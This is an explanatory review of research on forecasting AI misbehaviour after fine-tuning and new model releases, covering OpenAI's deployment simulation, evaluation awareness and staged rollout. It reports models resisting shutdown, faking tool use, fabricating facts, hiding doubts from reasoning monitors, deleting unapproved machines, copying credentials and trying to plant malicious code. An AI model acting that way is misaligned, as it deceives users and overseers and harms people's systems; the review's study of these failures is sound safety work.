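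Leading language models did poorly when asked for the probability that misbehaviour would rise. Their AUROC, the chance that a case where misbehaviour rose gets a higher forecast than one where it did not, was between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method, which reached 0.80, has a language model search the dataset for patterns that could corrupt behaviour and score them. A simple formula then combines the scores with how often each kind of misbehaviour has appeared before. On a test set split evenly between rises and non-rises, its forecasts were right 70% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing but still leaves many surprises. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, and when Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to filter training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

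People find the task hard too. Ye and colleagues used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause side effects such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers, who in 63% of trials picked a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50% for guessing. The best language model scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. When the only correct answer was the behaviour that the dataset was built to produce, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

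### How large are the misses?

Yes-or-no forecasts do not give a gap in the usual sense. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict rates. They average a dataset's activations, add a multiple of that average to the untrained model's activations, and see how its answers change. They tested this on datasets designed to make a model favour something that the text never mentions. The first three columns show how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

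| Favourite | Before | Predicted | Actual | Gap, in points | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | +4.2 | 1.3 |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | +76.4 | 7.1 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | −79.6 | −10.1 |

The first two forecasts were good and the last two were very poor. Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple in each case after seeing which gave the best result, so forecasts fixed in advance would probably have been worse.

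The New York result shows that a surprise can be misleading as a warning. Fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset with no hidden preference also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%. The huge gap between the predicted and actual rates therefore came from a general effect of fine-tuning on this model, and an alarm based on that gap would have pointed to the wrong cause.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made better forecasts in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study of a widely used dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They identified concepts in the activations for these answers, and predicted that concepts more common in the preferred answers would become more common after training. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes, but 58% when they were made for particular kinds of prompt, perhaps because many of those prompts were rare. They also noticed that the preferred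 answer to an unsafe request was often one that complied, and predicted that training would weaken the model's safeguards. The model's safety score did fall.

### Has anyone tested surprise as an alarm?

None of these studies tests whether the forecast error itself reveals harmful updates, and apparently no published study does. Chen, Lee and colleagues come closest, but their method gives a warning when the forecast of harm is high, whereas an alarm based on surprise would go off when the actual result differs from the forecast.

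The difference matters in practice. Here are three invented updates, with changes in a model's rate of sycophantic answers in percentage points. One alarm goes off when the measured rise is above 5, the other when the gap is above 5:

| Update | Forecast | Measured | Gap | Alarm on measured rise | Alarm on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +9 | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| B | +9 | +9 | 0 | Yes | No |
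| C | −8 | 0 | +8 | No | Yes |

Update B did harm exactly as predicted, so a team that looked only for surprises would have missed it. Update C was supposed to reduce sycophancy but failed. It did no harm on this measure, but the team learned that it had misunderstood its data.

If every forecast were zero, the two alarms would be identical. Forecasting is therefore worth the effort only if it reduces false alarms by accounting for expected changes, or if a surprise in one behaviour indicates harm in others that nobody has measured. The second possibility is untested, but it is more valuable because it could warn of side effects that nobody thought to look for.

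A proper experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect several hundred updates. The datasets from Ye and colleagues could supply many of the harmful ones, and ordinary training data the harmless ones. The two groups should match in superficial respects such as answer length, which *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found could explain much of an apparent change in alignment.
2. Choose two lists of behaviours, one to forecast and one to keep hidden from the forecasters. A single overall misalignment rate is not enough, because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways.
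3. Record a forecast and a margin of error for every behaviour on the first list before training starts. This includes any adjustable setting, such as the multiple that Wang and colleagues chose afterwards.
4. Train on each dataset several times, since Ye and colleagues found that some side effects disappear on retraining. Label an update harmful or harmless by its measured effect on the hidden behaviours, because the look of the data is a poor guide.
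5. Set the alarm threshold using a separate group of harmless updates, then report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on the rest.
6. Run three rival alarms at the same false-alarm rate: the measured change without any forecast, the forecast without any measurement, and a random choice.

With 200 harmful and 200 harmless test updates, a detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is accurate enough to show whether the alarm is useful. Harmful updates are much rarer in real training, though, so a larger share of alarms would be false there than in the test. The amount of compute needed should be manageable with small models, since Ye and colleagues have already fine-tuned five extra models on each of their datasets.

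If the gap alarm detected more of the hidden harm than the measured change did, a surprise would count as a warning in its own right. If it did no better, it would make more sense for teams to put their resources into testing more behaviours directly. Even a good result would need to be repeated on accidental side effects, like the one in Claude Opus 4.7, because datasets built by a search may cause more predictable failures.

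## Do forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour match what happens after release?

Replacing one language model with another is a single, very large update to the system that people use. OpenAI now forecasts how often each new model will misbehave, and it has compared one full set of forecasts with what happened after release. Some forecasts were accurate and others were badly wrong. On average, they were no better than assuming that the rates of misbehaviour would stay the same.

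### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, has the new model answer messages that users sent to the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. Keep each one up to one of the user's messages, and delete everything after it.
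2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of behaviours to track.
4. Count how often each behaviour on the list occurs. Fix these rates as the forecast, and fix the instructions for counting.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

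Another language model, the grader, does the counting. It labels only the last reply in each conversation.

The forecast resembles the surrogate in reinforcement learning. Let h be a conversation up to the user's latest message. Then

forecast rate = Σₕ d_old(h) × P_new(misbehaviour | h)

where d_old(h) is how often h comes up with the old model, and P_new is the probability that the new model misbehaves in its reply. The real rate depends on d_new(h), which nobody knows before release. But unlike the surrogate, deployment simulation runs the new model. In the two-room example, a simulation would find the bad action in the second room, though it would still undercount the visits there.

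Simulating a single reply also leaves out anything that builds up over several turns. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in early experiments, but the forecasts did not noticeably improve.

### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study left out business customers, programmers using the models through OpenAI's developer interface, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The results may not apply to these groups.

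The team forecast 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts. However, the main analysis does not test forecasts made before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

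### Up or down?

OpenAI usually anticipates harmful content by testing a new model on difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. If the new model fails more of these tests than the old one, OpenAI might expect more failures in real use.

Across the three releases with forecasts, the rate of a kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where both methods had made a prediction. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases (92%), while predictions from the difficult conversations were right in 7 (54%). Across all tracked behaviours that changed this much, including dishonest ones, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

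The comparison is a little unfair to the older method. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every test, so it predicted no change and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the older method in 7. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16. Deployment simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

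### No better than assuming no change

The team's main hypothesis was that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate, on average, than simply reusing GPT-5.2's measured rates. The hypothesis failed. Deployment simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Six of the behaviours show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies, and ρ is the real change from GPT-5.2 divided by the forecast change:

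| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.06 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 2.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.03 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | −0.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | −2.6 |

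A forecast scores worse the less probable it made the measured count, so common behaviours dominate the average. The large success on lying about tools almost exactly offset the large failure on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, and without it the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

Williams and colleagues point out that deployment simulation came closer to the actual rate after release than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The larger changes matter most for safety. But using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it is bound to do badly on the behaviours that changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

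A typing error in the registered analysis almost obscured the failure. The analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. With the error, deployment simulation had the better average score, though the difference was not statistically significant. The team found the error after seeing the outcomes and corrected it, which made its own method compare less favourably.

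A more realistic simulation did not improve every forecast either. At release, the system card (a safety report published with a model) for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast from the more realistic simulation was 36.5, but the measured rate was 63.4. GPT-5.2's earlier rate of 56.0 was closer to the measured rate than either forecast.

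OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the typical forecast across all three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough to tell a rare behaviour from a common one, but many behaviours change by less than a factor of 1.5 between releases.

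### The calculator miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later showed that an automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have found it before release. This is encouraging because nobody had specified what the search should look for. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent form of misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was the easiest to find.

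Predicting its rate in GPT-5.4 was much harder. The rate was forecast to fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 but rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the simulator again, this time on conversations that real users had held with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two factors:

measured / forecast = (measured / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / forecast)

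The first factor compares real and simulated replies by the same model to the same kinds of message, so any difference comes from the simulator. In the second factor, the model and the simulator are the same and only the conversations differ.

For GPT-5.4, the changed conversations never accounted for more than about a 2.5-fold error. The calculator forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the simulator must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the real service, and they have since replaced it.

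### Why the cause matters more than the size

The total gap can be small even when both parts of the forecast are wrong. Suppose the simulator halves the rate of some behaviour, but the old conversations contain twice as many opportunities for it as the new ones. The errors cancel, so ρ is 1 and the team doesn't discover either error until a later release in which they no longer cancel.

The remedies also differ. Errors from changed conversations should shrink as the new model becomes more similar to the old one, just as errors from an overlong step shrink when the step is shortened. The simulator's error would remain even if the two models were identical, just as training-inference mismatch remains when the update is zero. A team can measure the simulator's error before release by simulating the old model and comparing the results with its known rates.

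If the simulator causes a gap between predicted and actual rates, that gap is not evidence that training changed the model in an unexpected way. The 21-fold miss was therefore not evidence of a hidden flaw in GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking did rise threefold, but this was clear from the measured rates alone.

Conversations change even when the model stays the same. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more during a single release than between one release and the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during this time, so users were not the only cause. The team sampled conversations from long periods and now thinks using only the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

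OpenAI has since included this diagnosis in its reports. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) first tests the simulator on GPT-5.5, the previous model. The typical error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. The card then compares simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both cancel out.

However, OpenAI had changed the simulator so much by then that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published in April in the *GPT-5.5* system card. It says it will prioritise such checks in future. One solution would be to keep the old version of the measurement running alongside the new one for one more release.

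### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A forecast will be too optimistic if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. To find out how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own replies and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

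The team also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of cases in two groups of tests for scheming and cheating. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the real one, so using real messages seems to remove most of the clues that the model is being tested, at least in ordinary chat.

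The grader depends on the same written reasoning. For example, it counts a statement as a fabricated fact only if that reasoning indicates the statement is untrue. If a new model stopped writing down such doubts, the forecast and the measured rate would both fall, and the gap between them could stay at zero while users received just as many false statements.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. This is less of a problem for forecasts of harmful content, because a grader can usually recognise harassment from the reply alone.

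### Simulating tools

A chatbot mostly replies with text, but a coding agent also edits files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. Giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, and rebuilding every system as it was at the time is usually impractical.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate each tool's results. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from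 guessing.

Simulations using this method suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would take seriously unwanted actions in coding work more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI saw increases similar in size to those predicted when its staff began to use the model.

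GPT-6 Astra was forecast to misbehave less overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 seriously unwanted actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Although the total fell, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger concern here than in chat. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness stated in the models' reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, but awareness that did not appear there could still have contributed.

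### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI also tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who received free access to older models in return for agreeing to publication. The team had newer models answer about 100,000 of these conversations.

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts had an average error of 2.44-fold when based on WildChat and 1.75-fold when based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than guessing but well short of reliable.

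*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. An outside group could therefore have found the problem without OpenAI's data. But for the six behaviours most closely connected with tools and long tasks, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they are a poor guide to how coding agents behave.

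Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of 1 million is

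1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

If a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations on average, a team would need to test about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

OpenAI says its simulations cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Discovering an unknown behaviour takes more evidence than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues calculated that about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations gave them a 95% chance of finding every new type of misaligned behaviour that occurred more than about once in 35,000 conversations. They found no new types. The calculation assumes that their search never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and their only evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking.

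They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose all the catastrophic failures occur in the 0.1% of conversations that concern weapons. A sample of 1 million conversations about weapons would contain about 100 failures, and dividing the sample's failure rate by 1,000 would give the overall rate. This works only if the team knows which kinds of conversation are risky. If a new model can do things that the old one could not, the old conversations may contain no opportunity for the failure, and adversarial testing is a better way to find it.

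### Turning a gap into a decision

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small group first and widens access only if the results are acceptable. Before the first stage, a team could write down the highest acceptable rate for each behaviour, together with a forecast and its usual margin of error. It could then follow four rules:

- If the forecast is above the acceptable rate, do not release the model.
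- If the measured rate is above the acceptable rate, restore the old model, however accurate the forecast was.
- If the measured rate is acceptable but outside the margin of error, stop widening access until someone has found out whether the simulator, the users or the model is responsible.
- Otherwise, move to the next stage.

Calculator hacking shows how the third rule might work. If the first stage covers 100,000 replies, the forecast implies about 1.7 cases. Suppose 10 cases trigger the alarm. A rate double the forecast, about 3.4 per 100,000, would trigger it only about 0.3% of the time. The actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would almost certainly trigger it.

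A simpler alarm would have worked too. At GPT-5.2's rate, we would expect about 11 cases, so an alarm at 20 would have a false-alarm rate of about 1% and would still detect the rise more than 99% of the time. The forecast was more useful for predicting lies about tools. These became three times as common, almost exactly as predicted, so the third rule would not have applied. But a team with the forecast could have delayed the release and tried to fix the problem before any user encountered it.

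If the team checks the results every day, it needs a test that allows for repeated checking. It should also choose the first users at random where possible, because volunteers may use the model differently from everyone else.

OpenAI already releases some models in stages. It began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and continued testing before wider release. It required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and restricted its use for an initial period. Monitors also alert people who can stop the model's work. These measures create points at which someone could act on a gap between forecast and result, although they do not make such a gap a formal trigger for action.

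Rollback also has to be quick to be useful, and with the sycophantic GPT-4o update it took about a day.

### Planned changes to medical AI

US rules for medical devices include a more formal version of this process. A manufacturer may need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a device significantly, which is slow for software that improves with new data. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes the FDA has authorised without submitting a new application.

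The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely effects. It also recommends including plans to monitor performance in use. A manufacturer can use such a plan only if the FDA accepts it, and only for the changes it covers.

Suppose a device detects tumours in lung scans, and its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan might require the updated version to find at least 95% of the tumours in a separate set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the update found only 93%, the manufacturer would not install it. If it passed but then missed more tumours in hospitals than in the test, monitoring should reveal this.

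The main difference from deployment simulation is that an outside body reviews the tests before the manufacturer runs them. OpenAI chose its own forecasts and measurements, and could change its simulator between releases even though this made an earlier forecast impossible to check. But such a plan is easier to write for a device with one function than for a general-purpose language model, which may develop a behaviour that nobody thought to include, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking.

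### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old model stops the new one from doing further harm but does not undo the harm already done. In one case OpenAI describes, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without the user's approval, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later reported that unsaved work might have been lost. In another case, it copied login credentials to a different machine without permission. Replacing the model would not cancel those credentials, although their owner could.

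Harm can also spread beyond the company's own systems. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions in these tests included trying to plant malicious code in other people's open-source software. With a clearer prohibition, the number fell to 2 of 500. Nobody was harmed, and Astra sometimes suspected that the environment was not real. But if a model planted such code on the real internet, rolling back the model would not remove the code from other people's programs. Similarly, rolling back a faulty update that missed a tumour would not undo the harm if the patient's treatment started too late.

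A small first stage limits the number of such harms but does not prevent them. At the rate in OpenAI's simulation, Astra would take about six seriously unwanted actions in 10,000 coding tasks. If one such action could do lasting damage, a team needs to prevent it, for example by requiring a person to approve any deletion or by denying the model access to the credentials.
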